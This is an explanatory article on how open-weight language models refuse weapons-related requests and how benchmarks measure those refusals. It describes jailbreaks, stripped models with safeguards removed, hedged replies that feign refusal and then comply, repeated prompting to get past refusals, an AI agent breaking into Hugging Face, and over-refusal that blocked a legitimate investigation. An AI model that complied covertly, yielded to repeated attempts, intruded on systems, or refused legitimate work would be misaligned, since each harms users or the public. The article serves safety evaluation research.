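# How open-weight language models respond to requests for chemical, biological and explosive weapons

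## What does it mean for an open-weight model to refuse?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model and alter it. People can reach a closed model only through an interface controlled by its developer or a provider the developer authorises. Both kinds typically reply that they cannot assist when a user asks for help with a bomb or a nerve agent. A company that runs its own model can also filter and log conversations, ban users and correct the model. Once a model's weights are public, its tendency to refuse may be the only protection left, and anyone who has the weights can change that behaviour.

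A language model generates text piece by piece, according to probabilities determined by its weights, and it refuses when those probabilities favor declining the request. No separate component inside the model checks whether a request is allowed. The same weights hold both the tendency to decline and the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so a developer who releases the weights releases all of these together.

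The relevant requests concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. Chemical weapons use toxic substances to cause harm, biological weapons use pathogens or toxins, and radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear detonation. Much writing on AI risk covers only CBRN weapons because it focuses on mass casualties. Explosives belong on the list because attackers use them far more often than the other weapons.

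Testers often include untraceable firearms alongside CBRNE weapons, though they are not CBRNE weapons themselves. These guns have no serial number and are usually made or finished at home. States control firearms largely at the point of sale, through licences, background checks and serial numbers, and private manufacture bypasses these controls. The would-be maker lacks know-how, which a language model can supply. The same is true of home-made explosives, so the two kinds of request test much the same thing.

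### What a developer publishes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, explains that a neural network passes data through layers of connected units, and that a weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. Large models have billions of weights, and the biggest open releases have a trillion or more. In practice, publishing a model means putting a very large file of these numbers online with the code needed to run it.

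Developers can grant more or less access than that, and the report sets out seven levels. At the first and most restrictive, nobody outside the company can use the model. The second allows access through an application such as a chatbot, and the third through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. The fourth also lets customers train the model further through the API. People usually call these four levels closed. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights. The sixth adds the training data and code under a licence that restricts their use, and the seventh removes the restrictions. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam compares using a closed model to renting a car without permission to look at the engine.

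Only the last level is fully open source, though companies use "open source" loosely for anything a person can download. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licence terms and without their training code. The distinction is less important for refusals, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and change it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats publication of the weights as sufficient for an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, produced the framework jointly. Without the training data, however, outsiders cannot check what hazardous text went into a model.

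In late 2026 the main families of open-weight models come from China, the United States and France. Alibaba publishes Qwen, Moonshot AI publishes Kimi, Z.AI publishes GLM, and DeepSeek publishes models under its own name. The American families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron. Amazon joined them in December with its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. The French developer Mistral published the weights of the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in the autumn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open models lagged the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

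### How a model learns to decline

Training has two main stages with different purposes. In the first, pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular tendency to refuse requests. The model acquires any knowledge of toxicology or microbiology in the same way it learns French. A developer can remove hazardous text before this stage begins, and this pretraining data filtering changes what the model knows.

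Models learn to refuse in the second stage of training, post-training. Developers first train the base model on example conversations, which can include harmful requests paired with refusals. Annotators then rate the model's replies, and further training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of reply they rated highly more likely. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they create prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and train the model to respond to them properly.

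This training gives the model examples rather than a rule, so its behaviour on a request that resembles none of them depends on how well the learned pattern generalises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that human approval is a flawed stand-in for good behaviour, and that even a model with a perfect training signal can fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

Another difficulty, which better training data cannot fully remove, is that the wording of a request often does not settle whether it is harmful. In the report's example, a user asks about the main weaknesses of national plans for responding to biological threats. A public-health student and an attacker might ask that in identical words. A developer who trains a model to decline more of these requests will turn away more students. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it has practical consequences.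 Shivam relays an example from Nvidia. After an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, closed AI services blocked parts of the investigation because they could not distinguish the investigators from the intruders. Hugging Face reportedly turned to an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, running on its own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

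An investigator in that position hardly cares whether the model itself declined or a filter in front of it blocked the request, but this is the main thing to find out for someone who wants to know what refusal behavior remains once the weights are published.

### Knowledge, willingness and what gets through

Three properties are easy to confuse. The first is what information a model could state accurately if it never refused. The second is how likely the model is to supply that information when asked. The third is whether the surrounding system blocks the exchange, which it may do before the model processes the request or before the user sees the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between model and system with OpenAI's products: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

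Safeguards can be divided in the same way, into model-level and system-level. A model-level safeguard is a protection trained into the weights, such as the learned tendency to refuse, so anyone who copies the weights copies it too. A system-level safeguard is a protection around the model, such as a filter, an account check or a person reviewing logs, and it stays with whoever operates it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute, makes nearly the same distinction. It describes model-based defences as hard to separate from the model, and defences merely shipped alongside the weights as trivial to disable.

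Distinguishing a model's knowledge from its willingness to answer changes how one interprets a test result. A model with poor chemistry and no reluctance will answer a request about a chemical weapon with confident errors. It has failed to refuse, though its answer may not help an attacker much. A model that knows chemistry well and reliably declines reveals nothing as published, but refusal training does not delete the knowledge from its weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a capable team could get out of it after altering the weights. They cite evidence that the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger.

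The distinction between model and system also affects what a refusal rate means. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Mistral's own figure for its latest release, Mistral Large 4, which is an average refusal rate of 96.6% across three public tests. It also reports Mistral's warning that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to people who host the model themselves. Anyone relying on such a figure needs to know whether the testers queried the bare weights or a company's service, because only a result for the bare weights describes what a downloader receives, and only until someone changes them.

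### One request in three settings

Suppose a user asks for instructions for making an explosive device and gives no reason.

If the developer hosts the model, each request comes from an account whose owner the company may have checked. An input filter, usually a separate and smaller model, can block the request outright. If the request passes, the main model will probably decline it, and if the model answers anyway, an output filter can withhold the reply. The company also keeps a record, so it can link the request to others from the same account, close the account and inform the authorities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, said it had done roughly this with users whose activity could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic also used what it found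 to strengthen its safeguards, and a developer that hosts its own model can make such changes for every user at once. Each of these layers sometimes fails, which is the argument for having several. Filters use computing power and remain open to some attacks, and monitoring misses some kinds of misuse.

When a cloud company downloads an open model's weights and sells access to the model, the trained refusal remains, provided the company serves the weights as the developer published them. Any other safeguard is up to the company, which may run filters and check its customers, or do neither. The developer sees none of the traffic. The same request to the same model could therefore meet a trained refusal, filters and customer checks at one host, but only the trained refusal at another. Tse and colleagues observe that customer checks and monitoring shift to the businesses that deploy a model and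 the platforms that distribute it. But a platform such as Hugging Face or ModelScope never sees the request about explosives when it merely stores files for download.

Third-party hosts matter most for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, noted in a July 2024 report that large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. A request to a trillion-parameter model therefore often goes through a company that has terms of service, though the company may not check requests against them.

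Finally, when a user runs a smaller open model at home, the request never leaves the machine, so nobody else has a log and there is no account to suspend. Some developers publish a filter with their weights. The UK AI Security Institute thinks these filters are worth having because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but a user can choose not to run them. The model's trained refusal is then the only safeguard left. As NTIA also noted, the privacy that draws hospitals and banks to local models hides misuse too.

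A downloaded model that nobody has altered still declines many of the requests it declined on the developer's own service. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone," which is right about the safeguards around the model but a little too strong about those inside it. The remaining refusals may offer little protection, however, because a more capable group can remove them once and publish the stripped model for users who lack the skill to do it themselves.

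### Why nobody can recall the weights

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release, because other people then have copies on computers it cannot reach.

Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. It does not stop determined ones, who can look for a rehosted or saved copy. The UK AI Security Institute likewise expects a halt to downloads to slow a model's spread but not reverse it, and suggests that developers offer a safer replacement so that people stop using the withdrawn model sooner. This should work for people who want the better model, but those who want the old model's weaker refusals have good reason to keep it.

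Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to repair. If researchers find that a closed model answers a category of weapons request it should refuse, its developer can retrain the model or adjust a filter, and the change reaches every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each holder decides whether to install it, and products that other companies have built on the earlier weights keep the flaw until those companies fix them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international scientific exchange, describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because, once one developer publishes a model, the risks spread across countries and nobody can reverse the release.

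## How do researchers test whether a model refuses?

A developer's best chance to find out what an open-weight model will answer is before release, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Outside researchers usually test the model again after release, and both groups follow roughly the same procedure. They send the model a few hundred requests it should refuse and some it should answer, then count the refusals, which is the hardest step.

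FORTRESS, released by the data company Scale AI in June 2025, is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a fixed method of scoring) that covers threats to national security and public safety. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) explain how they built it and report results for the 500 harmful prompts they published. Scale AI's public ranking of models, *Fortress*, uses over 1,010 harmful prompts, including those 500 and a private set.

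### Choosing the harms and writing the prompts

Researchers first have to decide what counts as harm. Knight and colleagues started from existing law, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UN convention against organised crime, and chose three domains: CBRNE weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. They left out offensive hacking, partly because they could not set an objective threshold for a dangerous answer. Starting from law gives testers a reason other than personal taste for including a subject, but a treaty on chemical weapons does not settle which statements about chemistry a model should withhold.

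The 500 published prompts cover these subjects unevenly. CBRNE accounts for 180 of them, including 65 on explosives, 47 on radiological and nuclear weapons, 37 on chemical weapons and 30 on biological ones. Only nine concern illegal weapons, the category closest to untraceable firearms. OpenAI's o3 had a low risk score in that category, 3.57 out of 100, but with only nine prompts, one different reply could have changed the score by up to 11 points.

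Experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the prompts in March and April 2025 while trying out drafts on several leading models. A second expert reviewed each prompt. A prompt refined against one company's model tends to be harder for that model than for others, so Knight and colleagues tried to spread this unfairness evenly. They developed about a fifth of the prompts against models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the last fifth against models from other developers. They also concede that their red teamers lack the specialist knowledge of real attackers, which may affect both the prompts and how the answers were interpreted.

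Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one on a similar topic by the same writer. For example, one prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a historical crime, while the other asks about the history. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that a small Llama model refused 99% of a set of harmful prompts. Only its replies to harmless prompts could show whether it recognised the harm or declined anything resembling those prompts. In biology, where most users are students and scientists with legitimate questions, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explicitly aims to test the same balance between refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones.

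### Changing the stated reason and repeating the question

The refusal rate depends heavily on whether a request comes with a malicious reason, an innocent one or none at all. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, run by the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, therefore makes the same request in all three ways, according to Adam Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). In its October 2026 run, models gave usable answers just under 2% of the time to a self-declared terrorist and 16.9% of the time to a self-declared safety researcher, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). A test that used only openly malicious prompts would have greatly understated how often the models give usable answers.

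Part of that gap is defensible, since some questions from safety researchers deserve answers. But a model cannot verify who is using it, and no one else checks when it runs on a private computer.

Testers also need to send each prompt more than once, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's response to the same prompt flipped between refusing and complying. The average flip rate was 7.8% at the lowest temperature and 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0. Testers who ran each prompt once would have put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category.

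Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested refusals in biology in *RefusalBench* by sending every prompt to every model five times. They recorded both the most common outcome and the fraction of runs that ended in refusal. The fraction is more useful for weapons requests, because a prompt that a model answers in two of five runs counts as a refusal by majority, even though a user who asked five times would probably get the answer.

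### Grading the replies

The earliest graders were simple programs that searched each reply for phrases such as "sorry". They are cheap to run but can misclassify hedged answers, which warn or appear to decline and then supply what the user wanted. For example, a model may decline in its first paragraph and carry out the request in its second. The program records this reply as a refusal, although the user can skip the warning and get as much information as an open answer would give.

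FORTRESS avoids the problem by grading the content of the reply rather than its tone. For each harmful prompt, the experts wrote a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains particular kinds of actionable help beyond what a person could easily get elsewhere. Three AI models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every question, and the majority answer is used. If the majority answer is yes to two of five questions, the reply gets a harm score of 40. The average of these scores over all the harmful prompts is the model's average risk score, from 0 to 100. For the harmless prompts, a single cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, judges whether each reply is a refusal, and the percentage of refusals is the over-refusal score.

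The average risk score and the refusal rate measure different things. A score of 40 could come from a model that answered 40% of the prompts in full and declined the rest, or from one that gave every user a partial answer. A high score also does not establish that the answers were correct. Tech Against Terrorism gives a similar caution about its own benchmark. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the benchmark measures whether the model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it.

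Other tests sort replies into grades. *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) grades extremist content by severity instead of labelling it safe or unsafe. Weidener and colleagues use five grades from full compliance to no usable response, including partial compliance, for replies that address the task but leave out important parts. The choice of which grades count as refusals can affect the measured refusal rate more than the choice of model. Across all the models and prompts in RefusalBench, the refusal rate was 30.2% under a strict definition and 47.3% under a lenient one that also counted partial and unresponsive replies.

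AI judges make grading affordable at this scale, but they make mistakes. When Knight and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with human ones, about 8% of the panel's yes verdicts were wrong, and the panel missed about 6% of the cases where humans had said yes. Overall agreement was 89%, and slightly lower for CBRNE. Errors of this size have little effect on an average over 500 prompts if they fall in both directions. But a human expert should read the reply before anyone claims that a particular model gave a particular dangerous answer, because a single error could make that claim false.

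A badly designed judge can be much worse than this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes a judge that simply labelled each reply harmful or not harmful. On ordinary harmless prompts, it wrongly labelled between 61% and 70% of the replies from four models as harmful. On harmful prompts, the share of replies it labelled harmful almost exactly matched the share that were not refusals. The judge was apparently detecting whether the model had refused, so it added nothing to a simple count of refusals.

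All three FORTRESS judges are also among the models tested, and a model might be lenient towards answers that resemble its own. Taking the majority verdict of models from three companies reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Weidener and colleagues used no judge from a company whose models they were testing, until they added an Nvidia model late in the study. One of their three judges was also an Nvidia model, so they graded the added model with one of the other two judges and a new one from Meta, whose Llama was also being tested.

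### Turning the grades into a score

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Its counterpart for harmless requests is the over-refusal rate. Youden's J, a statistic borrowed from medical testing, combines them by subtraction:

J = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything or nothing has a J of 0, because it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A negative J means the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

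If a hypothetical model refuses 160 of 200 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones, its refusal rate is 80%, its over-refusal rate is 5%, and J is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. If someone then rereads the 160 refusals and finds that 20 are hedged answers, the number of refusals drops to 140, the refusal rate to 70% and J to 0.65, even though the model hasn't changed. The grading mistake shifted J by 0.10, which is more than the original J's margin of sampling error, roughly 0.07 either way for samples of this size.

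J gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake, which is questionable when the requests are about weapons. A second model that refused 95% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones would also have a J of 0.75. A biology teacher would prefer the first model, but a counter-terrorism officer would probably prefer the second. Researchers should therefore report both rates with J.

Unlike these measures, a severity-weighted score gives more weight to more dangerous requests. Suppose 50 of the 200 harmful prompts concern mass-casualty weapons, and a model earns three points for refusing each of those and one point for refusing each of the other 150, for a maximum of 300. A model that refuses 30 of the 50 and 110 of the 150 earns 200 points, or 67%. A model that refuses all 50 and 90 of the 150 earns 240 points, or 80%. Both models refused 140 prompts, so their plain refusal rates are both 70%.

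The choice of severity weights is a judgement about which harms matter most, and people can reasonably disagree about it. An average can also hide a single disastrous reply, so Tech Against Terrorism fails any model that scores below 90 out of 100 on a severity-weighted scale or that gives even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, whatever its score.

### What FORTRESS found in 2025

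Knight and colleagues tested 26 models released between May 2024 and spring 2025. Developers have since replaced nearly all of them, so the results no longer describe current models, but they still show why a benchmark needs both scores. The figures below come from Scale AI's ranking, which uses the private prompts as well as the published ones.

| Model | Weights | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
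|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | Closed | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 20.61 | 6.03 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 27.61 | 2.52 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 47.18 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Open | 56.43 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Closed | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, but it also refused about one in five harmless requests. DeepSeek R1 almost never refused a harmless request, but it supplied most of the harmful content requested. Across the 26 models, those with lower risk generally refused more harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The relationship was loose enough to leave room for improvement, though, since o3 came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk score with about a third as many over-refusals.

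The three open-weight models in the table had very different risk scores, and the largest Llama model, Llama 3.1 405B, did better than most of the closed models. Newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a risk score of 40.09, about twice that of the older Llama 3.1 405B. Knight and colleagues suggest that a developer's choices about design and safety training matter more than the release date.

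Scale AI has continued to add models to its chart, where the best risk score is now 8.24, with a margin of error of 1.93 points. With margins like this, small differences between scores mean little. Eight models, with scores from 14.79 to 17.04, share eighth place.

### How much a clean result proves

A model that refuses all of 100 harmful prompts could still have a failure rate high enough to matter. If the model answers each prompt with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 refusals therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 3%, but not lower ones. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials, so a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to one in a thousand.

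RefusalBench includes a small set of plainly harmful prompts that any well-trained model should refuse. Seven models each refused in all 75 trials, and Weidener and colleagues estimate each model's refusal rate at between 95.1% and 100%. That range is probably too narrow, because the 75 trials consist of 15 prompts sent five times each. A model's replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, so five of them provide less information than replies to five different prompts would.

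A small failure rate matters because users can try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing an answer, the chance of at least one answer in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A tester could also wrongly conclude that such a model always refuses, because it has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure.

The 64% figure assumes the attempts are independent, but in practice they are only partly so. Some prompts fail nearly every time and others hardly ever do, so repeating a prompt helps less than the calculation implies. Still, *The Instability of Safety* found enough prompts whose outcomes change between runs to make repetition a real weakness, especially on a user's own machine, where no hosting provider can notice the 50 attempts.

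Attackers can also choose among models. Knight and colleagues took the most harmful reply that any of their 26 models gave to each published prompt. These replies had an average risk score of 89.0, compared with 78.05 for the worst single model on the same prompts. A developer's own tests cannot measure the added risk from this choice because they cover one model at a time.

### Published prompts, other languages and hosted models

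Publishing the prompts lets other researchers repeat and critique a test, but it also puts the prompts on the internet, where developers collect training data. A model trained on a benchmark's exact wording may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming more cautious about the subject. Scale AI keeps part of FORTRESS private for this reason. However, its ranking gives only one combined score for each model, so readers cannot check whether a new model does better on the published part than on the private part.

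Some prompts about weapons are also hazardous in themselves, so Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of the 15 plainly harmful prompts and published a digital fingerprint of each. Researchers who obtain the text through approved channels can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the original. This is a reasonable compromise, though no one else can check the quality of the prompts.

Most of the evidence also concerns English. Refusal training works by example, so a model that saw mainly English examples may behave differently in other languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tests this in English and Korean. Because a Korean user might also ask about Korean places and institutions, it varies the language and the national setting separately across 1,235 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless counterpart. It still leaves out most of the languages in which people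 use open-weight models.

Where researchers test an open-weight model can affect the refusal rate they measure. Weidener and colleagues tested all 19 of their models, including the open-weight ones, through online services, and counted a reply as a refusal if the provider's filter blocked it. This made sense because they wanted to find out which services would help a working biologist, but their figures may overstate how often the open-weight models refuse when run from downloaded weights.

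Hosts also commonly put a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Weidener and colleagues tried several alternative system prompts on five models, using a subset of their test prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Because the effect can be this large, a refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the system prompt used.

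The best way to test an open-weight model is to run the published weights without any filter and record the settings. This is easy with a small model. For the largest ones, research groups often rent access from a host and have to trust the host's word that it serves the original weights and adds nothing.

### Plain questions and adversarial tests

The simplest refusal test is a direct one, in which the tester asks once, in plain words, and grades the reply. The first run of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark worked this way. Hadley describes it as close to the easiest examination a model could face and treats its failure rates as lower bounds. Real users may well ask again or continue the conversation after a refusal, which a direct test doesn't measure.

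In an adversarial test, testers try to get a harmful answer from a model that would refuse the plain request. Researchers call a successful attempt a jailbreak. These tests measure how often attempts succeed, and sometimes how much time or skill they take. They are closer to what a determined attacker would do, but they take a lot of work. Knight and colleagues note that an expert can spend hours finding a single weakness, while developers release new models faster than anyone can examine them by hand.

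Knight and colleagues wrote the FORTRESS prompts to be adversarial, so the risk scores should be higher than those from plain questions on the same subjects. But each prompt is a single fixed message that isn't adapted to the model's reply, and the researchers acknowledge that this may miss weaknesses that appear only over a longer conversation. Fixed prompts also get easier for models to handle over time, as developers train against the kinds of attack that were current when the prompts were written.

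Comparing scores across the two kinds of test is misleading. A model that answers 20% of plain requests has much weaker refusals than one that answers 20% of requests that experts designed to get past refusals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a public dashboard that gives separate scores for a set of risky virology questions and for resistance to jailbreaks.

If a model gives weapons information to anyone who asks plainly, a direct test is enough to show that its refusals are inadequate. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because it mainly shows that the model will refuse an unskilled person who gives up quickly. Neither kind of test covers users who alter the weights, since both use the model as its developer released it.

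## How often do open-weight models refuse requests about explosives, chemicals and firearms?

The pilot run of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026 tested 27 language models, 23 of them open-weight. The models refused around 80% of plain requests about explosives but only about a third of requests about improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms, according to Tech Against Terrorism's press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026).

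Tech Against Terrorism ran the benchmark again in October on more than 130 models, and three in five failed. It changed the models, the requests and the wording between the two runs, so comparing the results doesn't show whether refusals got better or worse over the summer.

### The July pilot

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models on 26 ways terrorists could misuse AI, chosen from a list of about 150. The models came from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and ranged from small ones with seven billion parameters to the developers' flagships. Two were stripped models, which the organisation included as a worst case.

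All the requests were in English, and the graders judged only the first reply. In this benchmark, "single-shot" means one question and one answer, although The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) explains the pilot's "single-shot" prompts as ones that first show the model a worked example.

Of nearly 2,500 responses, 57% were full refusals. The next largest category, at 15%, was hedged answers, which looked like refusals but went on to supply what the user wanted. About one in five of the replies that looked like refusals (15 out of 72) were of this kind. A program that only searched for refusal language could have reported a refusal rate of 72%.

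About a third of the responses (32%, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave usable help, which the organisation defines as more than a web search would easily turn up. Since 43% of responses were not full refusals, about 11% neither refused outright nor gave usable help.

A usable answer in this sense can still be wrong, and checking it takes expertise, particularly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The pilot's graders judged that nine of the 27 models had given at least one answer on a CBRNE subject that was both accurate and detailed enough to act on. Those nine could include the two models whose safeguards had been removed, so at least seven models with intact safeguards gave such an answer. This count doesn't show what share of all the usable answers were accurate.

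The averages also combine models with very different results. Full refusal rates ranged from almost 90% for some models to below 50% for one leading product, according to The National. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. Apart from the stripped models, two from Mistral ranked lowest. Mistral's own figure of 96.6% is for a newer model, Mistral Large 4, and comes from different tests, so it doesn't contradict this ranking.

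The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which makes the pilot's averages worse than they would be for intact models alone, but they account for only a small part of the poor result. If every model received the same number of requests, and if compliance means the same thing as usable help, removing the stripped models would lower the share of usable answers from 32% to about 27% and raise the share of full refusals from 57% to about 61%.

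### Differences between subjects

Refusal rates differ widely between explosives and the other weapons. Tech Against Terrorism interprets this as a sign that developers have trained their models to refuse the most recognisable threats and neglected the rest. This fits with how refusal training works, since models learn from examples and requests for bomb-making instructions are an obvious example to include. A request about an improvised chemical weapon may resemble the training data less.

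Refusal rates may also differ because some subjects include more innocent information than others. People can buy guns lawfully in many countries, and a model that explains how has not necessarily done anything wrong. The pilot also found a refusal rate of about a third for edged weapons, a category that includes kitchen knives. This explanation is much less persuasive for improvised chemical weapons, because it is hard to think of many requests about them that a model should answer.

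The exact percentages deserve little weight because they are based on few distinct requests. Tech Against Terrorism collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, or about 92 per model. It put each request in three versions with different stated purposes, so there were only about 31 distinct requests. If these were spread evenly over the 26 types of misuse, each type had little more than one. The figure for improvised chemical weapons could therefore depend on the wording of one or two requests, however many models answered them. The explosives figure may have a broader basis if it combines several types, but the press release doesn't give the number of requests behind it.

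How far a result applies also depends on what its category covers. A result on improvised chemical weapons is weak evidence about requests for military nerve agents, which developers may have addressed more thoroughly in training. The pilot's firearms acquisition category is about obtaining a gun, but the worry about untraceable firearms is mostly that people will make them.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found in a 2025 study that a prompt about privately made firearms and suppressors produced harmful content 68% of the time. The ADL tested 17 open models that September, including Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025).

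This is close to the result expected from the pilot's refusal rate of a third, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The ADL's result comes from a single prompt, which according to Jewish Insider also included a question about buying guns, so it can't show how often the models would have helped with manufacture alone.

The study's overall "guardrail scores" don't separately measure refusals of weapons requests either. Phi-4 scored highest, with 84 out of 100, and Gemma-3 lowest, with 57. But each score combines the rates of refusal, evasion of safety rules and harmful content across prompts that also covered antisemitic tropes and Holocaust denial, so a model could do well on those topics and badly on firearms.

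Another ADL prompt asked for the locations of synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them, and the models gave harmful responses in 44% of cases. The ADL acknowledged that these responses often contained wrong information, but it still counted them as harmful because it was testing whether the models would detect the danger in the request. That is a reasonable way to test willingness to answer, but people sometimes misread such percentages as the share of users who would get what they need.

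FORTRESS has enough published prompts on explosives and chemical weapons to compare the two more reliably than the pilot does, but too few on firearms. Its public ranking doesn't give scores by subject, so it can't show whether a new open-weight model has the same gap between explosives and chemicals as the pilot's models.

### The October run

The second run was much larger. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them. Each model received 627 requests. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* describes these as more than 200 requests in three rounds, with a different stated purpose in each round. That would mean 209 distinct requests per round, nearly seven times as many as in the pilot.

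A model failed the benchmark if it gave even one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90. Of the 134 models, 81 failed. Another 51 did not fail but gave some useful advice, according to The National, and only two passed. LBC identifies both as Anthropic models, so no open-weight model passed.

This standard is so strict that a model can refuse nearly everything and still not pass. The small open-weight models Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, and Falcon3-7B scored 97 and 99, as CBS News reports, but neither was among the two that passed. They must have either failed on a single complete answer or given enough help to land in the middle group.

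Strictness makes sense for mass-casualty subjects, because one complete answer may be all an attacker wants. But a model is more likely to fail when the test includes more requests. If a model gives a complete answer to one in 500 mass-casualty requests, it has about a 4% chance of failing a test with 20 such requests and about a 33% chance with 200. The share of models that fail therefore isn't comparable between runs that use different numbers of requests.

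LBC reports that 41 models gave at least four responses that a terrorist could use without further information, on subjects including attack planning, conventional weapons and CBRN weapons. If all 41 were among the 81 that failed, they make up about half of the failing models, and the other half gave at most three such responses or fell below the threshold score.

LBC also reports that 24 models gave a complete answer to a user who had plainly said he was a terrorist and intended mass harm. Some of the 24 may have been models whose safeguards had been removed. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026) lists 116 standard models, 13 with further training for specialised fields and 13 with altered safeguards. These total 142, which matches neither the 162 models tested nor the 134 ranked, and the press accounts leave it unclear whether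 the ranking includes the models with altered safeguards.

It is unclear whether the ranking includes the 13 stripped models, all of which failed. If it does, 68 of the other 121 models failed, or 56%, compared with 60% if it doesn't. Most intact models failed either way, but the number that gave a complete answer to a declared terrorist could be anywhere from 11 to 24.

The press coverage doesn't give separate October results for explosives, chemicals and firearms, so the larger run can't confirm the pilot's gap between subjects. Refusals may still have varied by subject. Enter.co reports that some models correctly refused to discuss mass attacks but failed on radicalisation, and that xAI's closed model Grok supplied a full plan for spreading a hostile narrative through anonymous accounts.

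Falcon3-7B's score of 99 is good evidence that it refuses terrorists' requests. But the benchmark contains only harmful requests, so the score doesn't show whether the model can tell a terrorist's request from a chemistry student's.

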